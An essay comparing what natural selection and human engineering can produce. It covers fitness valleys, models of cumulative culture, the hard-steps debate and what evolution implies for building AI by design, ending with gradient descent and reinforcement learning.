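Animals can build some of what they use instead of growing it. Termites build clay mounds several metres high, with shafts that let air through, and beavers fell trees to dam streams. A structure outside the body doesn't need to stay alive, so it can get far hotter than its builders. A termite mound even has some of what a furnace needs. Its earth withstands heat well, and the Haya people of Tanzania built iron-smelting furnaces partly from it.

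The termites have no fire, however. Nothing burns under water, and the land had little fuel until plants spread across it some 420 million years ago, so for most of the history of life no organism had a fire to use. Some plants have since evolved to benefit from wildfires. *Transition Processes in Technological Systems* (Möller, Speck and colleagues, 2025) describes cones that open in the heat and seeds that germinate in soil fertilised by ash. In northern Australia, people have reported kites and falcons dropping burning sticks on unburnt grass, apparently to drive out prey. The birds would have to find an existing fire, and nobody has seen them keep one going.

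Keeping a fire alive takes fuel and care. Termites eat wood, so they would be burning their own food, and a colony that was slightly bad at controlling fire could easily kill its young. People had more to gain from fire, which improved their fitness immediately and in ways unrelated to metal. *Evolution as Physics* (Bejan, 2016) calls controlled fire the first energy technology and lists better food, warmth, safety and a longer day among its benefits. Bejan dates it to two million years ago, although the earliest widely accepted traces are only about a million years old. On either date, more than 99% of the history of controlled fire came before anyone smelted copper.

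An open fire is still a poor furnace, and people needed other tools to make a better one. Leather bellows required a blade to cut the hide and a needle to sew it. Biologists have rarely, if ever, seen a wild animal shape one tool with another, though New Caledonian crows can use a short stick to fetch a longer one. Beavers build with their teeth and paws, and they would gain little from a steel axe because their teeth never stop growing.

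Beavers and termites inherit most of their building routines. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson found that young beavers built dams without ever having seen one, and that the sound of running water from a loudspeaker could start them building. Selection can change such a routine only if a mutation alters the behaviour and increases fitness. A fitness valley can therefore be just as hard to cross for the structures animals build as for their bodies.

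People kept the knowledge of smelting in their memories and tools, so they could revise it without waiting for a mutation. A smith who tried one new mixture of ore and flux a week would test about 1,500 in a working life of 30 years. A failed batch wasted some charcoal, whereas a harmful mutation can kill the organism that carries it. *Not by transmission alone* argues that innovation probably helps many species to adapt, with humans as an extreme case. It adds that researchers have studied how behaviours spread more than how animals invent them. For smelting, invention matters at least as much as transmission, because people who only copied each other would have gone on making campfires without ever smelting metal.

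Learning doesn't remove fitness valleys entirely. A smith who produced nothing useful for years would go hungry, which is one reason early metallurgy advanced through products people already wanted. But a family or patron could support a smith through a few bad seasons, while a harmful gene has no such support.

### Do evolution and engineering search in the same way?

The biologist Andreas Wagner and the writer William Rosen think that people exaggerate the difference between evolution and engineering. In *Spaces of the possible* (2014), they list nine features common to innovation in both. Both proceed by trial and error, and both go through long quiet periods broken by bursts of change. Information also passes between separate lines of development, as when bacteria pick up genes from other species or early car makers borrowed from bicycles. The same innovation often arises independently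 more than once. Animals evolved the ability to produce light several times, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

Evolution and engineering both put old parts to new uses. *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* gives the example of feathers, which kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, and compares this with engineers moving a device from one machine to another.

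Wagner and Rosen explain these similarities by imagining every possible design as a point in a space, where neighbouring designs differ by one small change. In 2011, Karthik Raman and Wagner explored such a space using logic circuits, the building blocks of digital computers. They found that circuits with very different wiring could compute the same function, and that a series of small changes could often turn one into another while preserving that function at every step. Circuits with new functions lay close to these paths, and much the same is true of proteins.

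The two authors believe that a shared theory can help break down the division between biological and technological innovation. According to Wagner Lab's *Research*, the group is asking whether the principles of biological innovation also apply to technology. If they do, engineers could use evolution's powers. Wagner's book *Arrival of the Fittest* (2014) identifies an important difference in how parts connect. Any amino acid can join any other through the same kind of bond, so even a random rearrangement produces a chain. Most machines have no such standard connection, so an engineer would have to work out how to join half a steam engine to half a loom before the combination could do anything.

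If Wagner is right, evolution should have the least difficulty producing technologies that engineers build from standard parts. Layzell's evolved radios fit this well, since the transistors on the board could connect in almost any pattern.

Engineers can also combine distant ideas on purpose. Kell and Lurie-Luke (2015), in *The virtue of innovation*, compare making small improvements to climbing the nearest hill, and disruptive invention to searching much farther away. Their examples include 3D printing, which combined printing, materials science and three-dimensional design. Möller and colleagues cite Brian Arthur's similar view that radically new technologies come from combining older ones. They also quote the zoologist Günther Osche, who told students that nature can't put up a sign reading "closed for reconstruction".

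Evolution and engineers therefore move through a shared space of designs in different ways. The space also changes over time. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* argues that some spaces, such as the set of all gene sequences, exist in advance, while others come into being as evolution proceeds. New spaces seem to arise in technology too, since nobody could have improved a radio circuit by small changes before there was wire to build one.

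Wagner and Rosen make a good case that evolution and engineering search in similar ways. Their argument is much weaker for materials, because no recombination of proteins will produce titanium.

### Did evolution make radios after all?

People evolved, so one could object that evolution has already made radios, steam engines and steel through them. *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?* comes close to this view when it calls nature "the ultimate technologist".

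The best-known version draws on the extended phenotype, Dawkins's 1982 term for the effects of genes beyond the body. A beaver's dam counts as an effect of the beaver's genes, just as its flat tail does. According to Rothenhäusler's *Begetting machinery II*, sociobiologists of the 1970s and 1980s increasingly thought of human artefacts in these terms.

Bejan, a mechanical engineer, argues that people and their technology form a single "human & machine species", in which a heat exchanger is comparable to an animal's toenails. Part of his evidence is that speed rises as the one-sixth power of mass in both aircraft and flying animals. But the same relation would hold for anything that flies on wings, so it doesn't show that aircraft and people belong to one species. If the shape stays the same, wing area grows as the two-thirds power of mass. Lift is proportional to wing area times speed squared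 and has to equal weight, so speed grows as the one-sixth power of mass.

Radios also fail an important test for an extended phenotype. Genes for building better dams spread because they help beavers to leave more offspring. Radio sets went from sparks to vacuum tubes to transistors in about 60 years, far too quickly for selection on human genes to have played any part, and the spread of Marconi's design did not depend on how many children he had. Dawkins argued in 2004, for much the same reason, that the term should not cover human buildings.

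The objection is correct in a looser sense, because selection produced the brains and hands that made the first radio. If we accepted it, radio would become something that evolution has produced in only one lineage, after more than three billion years. Very little would be fundamentally beyond evolution's ability, because human engineering would count as one of its routes. Even a partly titanium skeleton would count as a product of evolution, since patients with artificial hips already have one.

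The verdicts in the table would stay the same, because they are about what selection on genes can build directly. But the difficulty for all six technologies would lie in one earlier step, the evolution of a species able to invent them. The question would then be why that step took so long and, as far as anyone knows, happened only once.

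## Whether the same barriers slowed the evolution of intelligence

Unlike metal bones, heat engines and radio, human-level intelligence did evolve. Selection on genes produced it from protein, fat and salt water, so evolution was not fundamentally unable to do so, and every intermediate form must have survived well enough to breed. But the path may still have been very hard to find. Humans are the only known case, and they would observe that intelligence had evolved however unlikely that was, because without it nobody could make the observation. The barriers that stopped the other technologies could therefore have slowed the evolution of intelligence without stopping it.

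### Temperature and construction

A brain grows and runs at body heat, so evolution could produce one without high temperatures. Living tissue does limit a brain's speed, because nerves carry signals far more slowly than wires do. A slow brain can still be intelligent, but it has to compensate by running many parts at once. The human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and all of them need food. The lack of high temperatures may therefore have affected the evolution of intelligence indirectly, by increasing the amount of food an intelligent brain needs.

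Serial construction is no obstacle to growing a brain, because a brain works while it grows. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, yet it already controls breathing and allows the baby to recognise its mother's voice.

Learning more closely resembles a long series of steps with a late payoff. A child spends years learning to track an animal before bringing home any meat. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues found that hunter-gatherers typically eat more than they produce until their late teens, whereas young chimpanzees mostly feed themselves from about the age of five. Relatives provide the rest of the human child's food, much as yolk feeds an embryo.

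A long childhood only works if enough children live to make up for the food they ate. If 2% of the young die each year, about 70% reach the age of 18, but if 10% die each year, only 15% do. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, make the more general point that animals in deadly environments have less time to benefit from being able to learn, because their expected lives are shorter. In many species, too few of the young would survive a long childhood for it to be worthwhile, even if it made the adults highly intelligent.

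### What a large brain costs

According to Bostrom and Sandberg, the human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, so a gram of brain uses about ten times as much as the average gram of body. The share is 60% in newborns and stays high for years. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain's glucose use peaks at around age five, when it equals about two thirds of the body's resting energy use. Children's bodies grow most slowly at about the same age, probably because the brain uses so much of the energy.

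Large heads also make birth dangerous. Walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be, and a newborn's head barely fits through it. Evolution got around this limit by moving more of the brain's growth to after birth. A chimpanzee is born with about 40% of its adult brain size and a human with about 30%. As a result, human infants are more helpless, and Bostrom and Sandberg note that slow maturation was much riskier for ancestral hunter-gatherers than it is today.

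These burdens are large in total but small at each step. If the brain takes 20% of a person's energy, making it 10% bigger takes about 2% more food, or roughly half a banana a day for an adult. A slightly bigger brain could therefore make up for the extra energy it uses by helping its owner find slightly more food. This looks more like a slope that evolution could climb whenever the benefits outweighed the burdens than like a fitness valley.

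For most animals, the benefits of greater intelligence apparently don't outweigh the drawbacks. Bostrom and Sandberg cite bats that hunt in open air, which have few obstacles to avoid and smaller brains for their size than other bats. Human-level intelligence would have been a burden to many species, much as a working heat engine would be.

Even in human ancestors, selection for bigger brains was weak on average. One measure of selection is the selection differential, the difference between the average for those who become parents and the average for their whole generation. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a selection differential on brain weight of only 0.0004 per generation during the Pleistocene (about 2.6 million to 12,000 years ago). They don't give a unit, but if it is the standard deviation, which is about 130 grams for human brains, parents' brains were on average about a twentieth of a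 gram heavier than their generation's.

The fossils suggest a similarly slow pace. Brains grew from about 600 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over roughly two million years, or 80,000 generations, which averages about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that trade-offs held brain size back even while it was evolving quickly. This seems right, but the growth could have come in short bursts of strong selection between long periods with none.

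Brain size is also a poor guide to ability. Among living people, the correlation between brain size and measured cognitive ability is about 0.33, so size accounts for only about 11% of the variation. A raven's brain weighs around 15 grams, less than many monkeys' brains, but its forebrain alone contains more than a billion nerve cells. If evolution could have made a human brain much more compact, the disadvantages of a large brain would be a weaker explanation for why intelligence is rare.

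### Octopuses, crows and elephants

A mind with only some human abilities is still useful to an animal, whereas a partly built radio is nearly useless. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom point out that octopuses nonetheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, hide food and deceive rivals who might steal it. Elephants, which split off about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

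All these abilities help the animals that have them. A crow that can fish a grub out of a log gets food right away, whether or not its descendants become more intelligent. Such cases make it unlikely that evolution faced an extreme barrier between the first nervous systems and an animal as clever as a crow.

The evidence is weaker above that level. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a clever animal's brain may work in a way that does not scale up to human level, just as a chess program can beat any person and be useless for everything else. Behaviour can also be misleading. A captive crow named Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food, but biologists later found that wild crows of the same species often bend twigs, so she may have been using a habit of the species rather than inventing a solution.

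The separate lineages may also have inherited the same lucky advantage. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. That worm-like ancestor could also have had some obscure feature that made its descendants' nervous systems unusually easy to improve. In slides for a talk, Shulman lists this possibility with two others: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the level of a crow or octopus, or there may be a very hard step in between.

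If human-level intelligence evolves easily, one might expect several species to have it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to evolve it may prevent others from doing so, since people have taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user and driven many other species to extinction. That can explain why no second species has caught up with us, but not why none reached that level before people existed. Octopuses have been around for well over 100 million years, though nobody knows how intelligent the early ones were.

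An octopus also cannot pass on what it learns, and more brainpower would not change that. It lives for only a year or two, mostly alone, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch.

### Nothing worth copying

No one could invent a radio alone from nothing. Marconi relied on centuries of other people's work with metals, glass and electricity. Passing on knowledge and improving it over generations is called cumulative culture, and it may be a harder evolutionary step than cleverness.

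Many animals have culture in a weaker sense. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) cites a review that lists 97 cases of socially transmitted feeding habits in animals as varied as baboons, sparrows, lizards and fish. Young rats, for example, come to like a food they have smelled on other rats' fur. But an animal could learn nearly all of these habits on its own.

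Boyd and Richerson explain the difference between local enhancement and observational learning with the example of an early human relative who discovers how to strike sharp flakes from a stone. In local enhancement, companions who spend time nearby will be near suitable stones too, and some may discover flaking for themselves. This can keep a habit going for generations. But if one talented individual finds a better way to strike, the improvement is lost when that individual dies, because the others each have to discover flaking on their own. Improvements build up only if others can learn the new technique by watching, which is observational learning.

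It is easy to see why a species with observational learning would keep it. Boyd and Richerson built two mathematical models to find out how it could get started. The first works like this:

- A skill adds D to the fitness of anyone who has it. In each generation there is a chance γ that the environment changes and makes the skill useless, so that everyone needs a new one.
- An individual learner works out the skill alone with probability δ, at a cost C_I.
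- A social learner watches n random members of the previous generation. If any of them has the skill, the social learner copies it at a cost C_S. Otherwise the social learner tries to work it out alone.
- The ability to copy has a fixed cost K, for example for extra brain tissue, whether or not there is anything to copy.

When social learners are rare, nearly everyone they watch is an individual learner. The ability to copy then spreads only if:

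[1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ] (1 − γ) [D(1 − δ) + C_I − C_S] > K

The first bracket is the chance that at least one of the n individuals has the skill. The second is the chance that the skill still works, and the last is the advantage of copying the skill over trying to work it out.

Once social learners are common, skills build up because each generation copies what the last one knew and a few more individuals work out the skills for themselves. When each learner watches one individual (n = 1), Boyd and Richerson show that the benefit of copying is the left side of the formula divided by γ + (1 − γ)δ. This divisor is small when the skill is hard to invent and the environment rarely changes, which makes the benefit much larger.

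The table shows the results for a skill that raises fitness by 10%, an environment that changes once in a thousand generations on average, and an equal fitness penalty for both ways of learning.

| Chance of inventing the skill alone | Benefit of copying when copiers are rare | Benefit when copiers are common |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 5.0% |

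Suppose the ability to copy reduces fitness by 1%. For a skill that one individual in a hundred can invent, a population of copiers would gain 9% in fitness. But the first copier would gain only 0.1%, less than the 1% it loses, so selection would remove the ability before it could become common.

In this model an individual either has the skill or lacks it, so nobody can improve it. In the second model, behaviour can be closer to or further from the best possible, and each individual closes a small fraction of the gap by learning. If that fraction is 2%, the first animal able to copy gets a head start of only 2% of the gap. After 100 generations of copying and improving in a stable environment, the population would have closed 87% of the gap (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Boyd and Richerson conclude that there is an "adaptive valley" between an animal without observational learning and the benefits of cumulative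 culture.

Le Page argued that a radio receiver is useless where nobody transmits, and a mind built for learning complex skills is similarly wasted where nobody has any. This is the closest parallel between intelligence and radio, but it isn't exact, because the first copier gets a small benefit from skills that others have worked out alone, whereas the first radio receiver might get none.

### Ways around the barrier

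Boyd and Richerson think that observational learning probably began as a side effect of another ability. One candidate is theory of mind, the understanding that others have their own beliefs and goals. An ape could use it to predict what a rival will do, which is useful even if no other ape has it, just as ears were useful before animals had voices. The same ability would help the ape see what a companion is trying to achieve with a stone, and so copy the companion.

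*The Pleistocene and the Origins of Human Culture* (1998) argues that simpler social learning was a precondition for the ability to learn complex traditions, and that many animals became better learners during the Pleistocene but only the human lineage overcame the barrier to that ability.

The barrier in the model also depends on how many others a copier watches. A copier who watches 30 others instead of one is much more likely to see someone with the skill. In the example where one individual in a hundred can invent it, the rare copier's benefit rises from 0.1% to 2.6%, which more than offsets a 1% disadvantage. Animals in large, tolerant groups could therefore have faced a much lower barrier than solitary ones.

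Boyd and Richerson assume that learners watch random members of the population, but young animals mostly watch their mothers. A mother who can copy will often have young who can as well, so a family could build up skills while copiers were still rare in the population. With the same numbers as before, each new generation would have a slightly better chance of inheriting the skill, and after about eleven generations the ability to copy would become a net advantage. By then it would have reduced the family's descendants by only about 5%, a loss small enough for chance to offset.

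But this works only if copying rarely fails. If one young animal in ten failed to learn the skill from its parent, the share of the family with the skill would level off at around 9%, and the benefit of the ability would never quite offset its 1% disadvantage. A larger group is safer because someone else usually still knows what a parent failed to pass on. Human ancestors may have needed both to copy well and to live among tolerant companions, a combination that few animals have.

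### Can other animals do it?

When Boyd and Richerson were writing, most researchers thought that only people, songbirds and perhaps chimpanzees learned new behaviour by watching. Capuchin monkeys, which use tools and live in groups, seemed unable to learn this way in the laboratory. Two experiments published in 2024 suggest that the ability is more widespread.

Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box in which a bee had to push one tab aside and then another to reach sugar water. The first push brought no reward. No untrained bee solved the box, even in colonies that had it for 24 days. The researchers taught a few bees by temporarily adding a reward after the first push, then let 15 other bees forage alongside them. Five of the 15 learned both steps without ever receiving the extra reward.

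Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar test with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold open a spring-loaded drawer, put the ball in and close the drawer. None managed it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned to do it.

Both experiments suggest that animals can pick up skills that they would be very unlikely to invent alone. A bee's brain has only about a million nerve cells. If so little tissue is enough, the ability to learn from others may be a much smaller burden than the 1% in the example above, which would let it spread even when there is little to learn.

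But people invented the skills in both cases, and neither group went on to improve them. In nature an animal would have to invent the first step without a reward or a trainer. Pigeons provide some evidence of improvement. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro had pairs of homing pigeons fly home repeatedly, each time replacing the more experienced bird after several flights. Over five such generations the routes became straighter than those of single birds or fixed pairs. However, a flight path is simple to improve, and once it is straight it can't be improved further.

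These results make the model's central claim more plausible. If bees can learn things they could not invent, they may mainly lack something worth learning. They also have little chance to accumulate what they learn, because a bumblebee colony dies in the autumn and only the young queens survive the winter.

### Words and listeners

Language has a version of the same problem. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the two hardest steps on the way to technological societies were the genetic code and symbolic language. In both, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the code helps to produce its own interpreter. Genes, for instance, encode the molecules that read them. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that such a system can reach a stable state only by a narrow path, and that small disturbances easily knock it off that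 path.

The comparison fits the genetic code better than language. A cell with half a working translation system might make no useful proteins, but two apes can benefit from sharing a single warning call. Many animals have calls with fixed meanings, and bonobos combine some of theirs. Humans can also create a language quickly. Deaf children in Nicaragua did so within a few years, after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. This suggests that once human brains exist, a code and its interpreters can develop together fairly easily. If language was a hard step, the difficulty was probably in evolving those brains.

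### Hard steps or a slow planet?

The timing of human evolution is another clue to how hard intelligence was to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared after much of Earth's habitable period had passed. He thought this would be a strange coincidence if intelligence usually evolved quickly, but expected if it required one or more hard steps, each so unlikely that it would typically take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all the steps happened in time, the last would usually come late.

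Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected time of step *m* out of *n* on such a lucky planet as:

t = m × (habitable lifetime) / (n + 1)

Earth will probably have been habitable for about 5.5 billion years by the time the brightening Sun makes it too hot. If there were four hard steps, we would expect them at about 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years, and people appeared at 4.5. At that spacing of about a billion years, roughly one hard step would have happened since the first nervous systems, although the actual times can vary a lot. Shulman and Bostrom also infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

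Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps. In their view, intelligent life appeared late because conditions on Earth did not allow it earlier. The air contained almost no oxygen for the first half of Earth's history, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53–59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88%. For the first 91% of Earth's history, then, neither people nor smelting would have been possible, however easily intelligence might have evolved.

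This leaves the question of why the supposed hard steps, such as complex cells and animals, each seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest that other lineages took the same steps and died out, or that the first to succeed filled the available space and kept others out. For example, a larger cell captured a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, which gave rise to the ancestors of plants. Biologists long thought this event was unique, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three of its photosynthetic species are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would not know they had existed.

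The evolution of animals may also have required a smaller change than it appears. Ruiz-Trillo, Casacuberta and colleagues (2026), in *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals*, report that most of the genes animals need already existed in their single-celled relatives, and cite an estimate that only about 25 genes are unique to animals. However, a new arrangement of existing genes can still be unlikely.

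Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and two of its defenders have given reasons to keep it. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson grants that any single transition might have been waiting for the right conditions. But he argues that the big transitions are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict both patterns, whereas slow environmental changes would produce them only by coincidence. Hanson adds that if intelligence evolves reliably on planets like Earth, something else has to explain why nobody has seen signs of it elsewhere.

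The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers choose which events to count, and only some lists include multicellular life. Hanson's point about the empty sky is harder to answer, although people have searched only a tiny part of it.

Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays but keeps some of the hard steps. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved hundreds of millions of years before oxygen built up in the air, and complex cells existed for more than a billion years before large animals. If such delays took up about 1.5 billion years, about four billion years were left for the hard steps, which took three billion. The formula above then suggests three hard steps, in line with Watson's own answer of two or three. The best candidates Watson discusses are photosynthesis and complex cells, both of which came long before brains.

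Even if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, a lack of it can't explain why intelligence took so long to evolve once there was enough. Animals had enough oxygen for nearly 400 million years before anyone lit a fire. Dinosaurs were common for more than 160 million of those years, and no known dinosaur had a brain anywhere near as large relative to its body as a human's.

Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our relatives, until our species drove the others to extinction. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and used fire. But they and modern humans descend from a common ancestor that lived well under a million years ago and already had a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. Neanderthals are therefore good evidence that the last steps toward human-like intelligence were easy, but they provide little evidence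 about the earlier steps.

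## What follows for building intelligence by design

Some researchers have long taken the evolution of intelligence as encouragement to build it. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that the existence of several intelligent animals should give us "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". Birds, bats and insects had likewise demonstrated flight before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that evolution produced human intelligence without a miracle, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too before long.

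Shulman and Bostrom break the argument into smaller steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not very hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long.
5. Engineers will therefore build human-level machine intelligence before long.

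They accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The second and third are doubtful. "Not very hard" here means roughly that evolution would produce human-level intelligence on most planets with life.

The third premise is a claim about engineers, so biology alone can't support it. Flight evolved separately in insects, birds and bats, yet engineers still can't build a robot the size of a fly that finds its own fuel. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that someone with enough faith in engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would already expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

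### Why our own existence is weak evidence

An example shows the problem with the second premise. Suppose a million planets have life. If intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, it might appear on half of them, and 500,000 civilisations would find that evolution had produced them. If it is very hard, it might appear on only one. That civilisation would find the same thing, and the other 999,999 planets would have nobody to notice that intelligence hadn't evolved there. Since every civilisation makes the same observation, none can use it to tell how hard intelligence is to evolve.

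This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Shulman points out in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that animal sonar is different, because a planet can have observers without sonar. If one theory predicted sonar on 1% of planets with civilisations and another predicted it on 90%, finding sonar in bats on Earth would favour the second theory by 90 to 1.

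Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and the two main rules give different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. In the example, everyone in that group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether evolving it was easy or hard. So if you began by thinking the two cases equally likely, you should still think so.

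The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours theories with more observers like you. If each civilisation has about the same population, the odds are now 500,000 to 1 that intelligence is easy to evolve. Shulman compares this to a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The analogy is doubtful, because people whose phones don't ring still exist, whereas people who never evolved don't.

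Self-indication supports the second premise almost regardless of what biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which "hard" means that intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000. Even if the biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not hard. The same rule implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we gave that any chance to begin with. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such strong conclusions from so little evidence.

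Under self-sampling, the answer depends on biological evidence, including the separate evolution of clever animals and the timing of the hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom think this evidence gives the second premise mixed and perhaps moderate support. The support is strongest for the period after the first nervous systems appeared, unless those nervous systems were unusually easy to improve. That period is also the most relevant to AI, since engineers don't need to evolve a cell.

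### What metal, engines and radio add

The conclusion could be true even if the second premise is false. As far as anyone knows, no other organism has made titanium, run on a boiler or sent a radio message, but people have built machines that do each of these things. So something can be very hard or impossible for evolution but not very hard for engineers. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as further examples.

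This makes evolution's successes more informative than its failures. Engineers could in principle repeat the search that led evolution to something, which puts an upper limit on how hard it is to build, but evolution's failure to produce something sets no lower limit.

We can't use these technologies to estimate how often engineers succeed where evolution fails, because the list includes only things that engineers succeeded in making. A fair list would include things that neither evolution nor engineers have produced, such as a nuclear fusion power station or a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. It would also have to include inventions that nobody has thought of, so nobody could compile it.

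The reason something was hard to evolve affects whether we should expect it to be hard to engineer. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that human-level intelligence is fairly easy to engineer, and you then learn that it was very hard to evolve. If the obstacle was specific to evolution, such as the food that a large brain needs, you have no reason to change your estimate.

Now suppose the obstacle applies to any kind of search, because very few designs think well. You might then give a 90% chance of its being hard to evolve if it is hard to engineer, but only 10% if it is easy to engineer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is easy to engineer falls to:

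(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

If you don't know which kind of obstacle it was, the answer is a weighted average of the two results:

| Chance that the obstacle was specific to evolution | Chance that intelligence is fairly easy to engineer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 100% | 50% |

The inputs are invented, but two results don't depend on their exact values. Learning that intelligence was hard to evolve never makes it look easier to engineer, and may not make it look any harder. The technologies show that some obstacles are specific to evolution, but which row of the table applies to intelligence depends on the brain itself. The brain's energy use, long childhoods and the lack of anything to copy are mostly problems for evolution, while a shortage of workable designs would also hinder engineers.

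### Running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom also consider a version of the argument that relies on computing power instead of clever engineers. If evolution could produce intelligence, people could simulate evolution on a fast enough computer. They estimate how fast it would need to be to repeat the evolution of nervous systems in one year:

- **Nerve cells alive at once:** 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ nerve cells each make 10²⁴. Allowing ten times as many to cover other animals gives 10²⁵.
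- **Speed:** fitting a billion years into one requires running 10⁹ times faster than life.
- **Detail:** a very simple model of a nerve cell takes about 1,000 calculations per second. More abstract models could take a thousand times fewer, and the most detailed take about 10¹⁰.

Their estimate is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS (floating-point operations, or basic calculations, per second), sustained for a year. Their inputs actually multiply to about 10³⁴ at the low end, which strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed about 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, only just reaching the bottom of the published range.

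An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Mutations that always kill kept recurring, and much of natural selection acted on contests between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding such waste could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they have no good way to tell which. Their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings. Real robots wouldn't need a simulated world, but they might need millions of years to repeat the important steps.

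This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The lowest estimate for repeating evolution, 10³¹ FLOPS for a year, comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ calculations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, cites Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as stating that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ in training. A commenter replied that the largest may have used more. Repeating evolution would take about three trillion times as many calculations as 10²⁶, even by the lowest estimate. AI developers didn't need to repeat evolution because they had a more efficient way to search and a great deal of human writing to learn from.

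### Designed outside, searched inside

Engineers design the chips that AI runs on, the layout of the network and the training method, but they don't write most of the AI's abilities. A language model starts as a network with random settings, called parameters, and learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. It is trained by a method called gradient descent. After each batch of text, a computer works out for every parameter whether raising it slightly would improve or worsen the predictions. It then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that improves the predictions.

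Natural selection has no gradient to guide it, because mutations occur at random. In a network with *n* parameters, a small random change typically yields about 1/√*n* of the improvement of an equally large step along the gradient, or about a millionth for a trillion parameters. Half of all random changes make the network worse. Calculating the gradient takes only a few times as much computing as making the predictions.

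Gradient descent is still a local search, so it can get stuck where no small change improves the result. But it gets stuck less often than evolution does, partly because a model has so many parameters that some small change usually helps. The scoring also rewards partial success. A language model that gives the right word a 3% chance scores better than one that gives it 2%, whereas half a radio may not benefit an animal at all.

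The people who run the training can make larger jumps. They can discard a network, redesign it and accept months of worse results. This is directed design, but some of their progress resembles tinkering. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. It later proved good for generating images too, much as feathers proved good for flight.

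The choice of what to train for was a bigger leap. In the conversation *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, discussed how GPT came about. The AI company DeepMind had hoped to solve intelligence through games, while Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to predict the next piece of text. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the conversation by 张, says O'Neill considers Radford's choice a flash of human intuition that no optimisation produced. Present AI therefore combines both kinds of search, because people chose the goal and the general design, and a local search found the abilities.

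Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how companies hire experts to build the tasks. For example, a specialist in cross-border company buyouts might supply simulated documents and spreadsheets, along with criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these environments.

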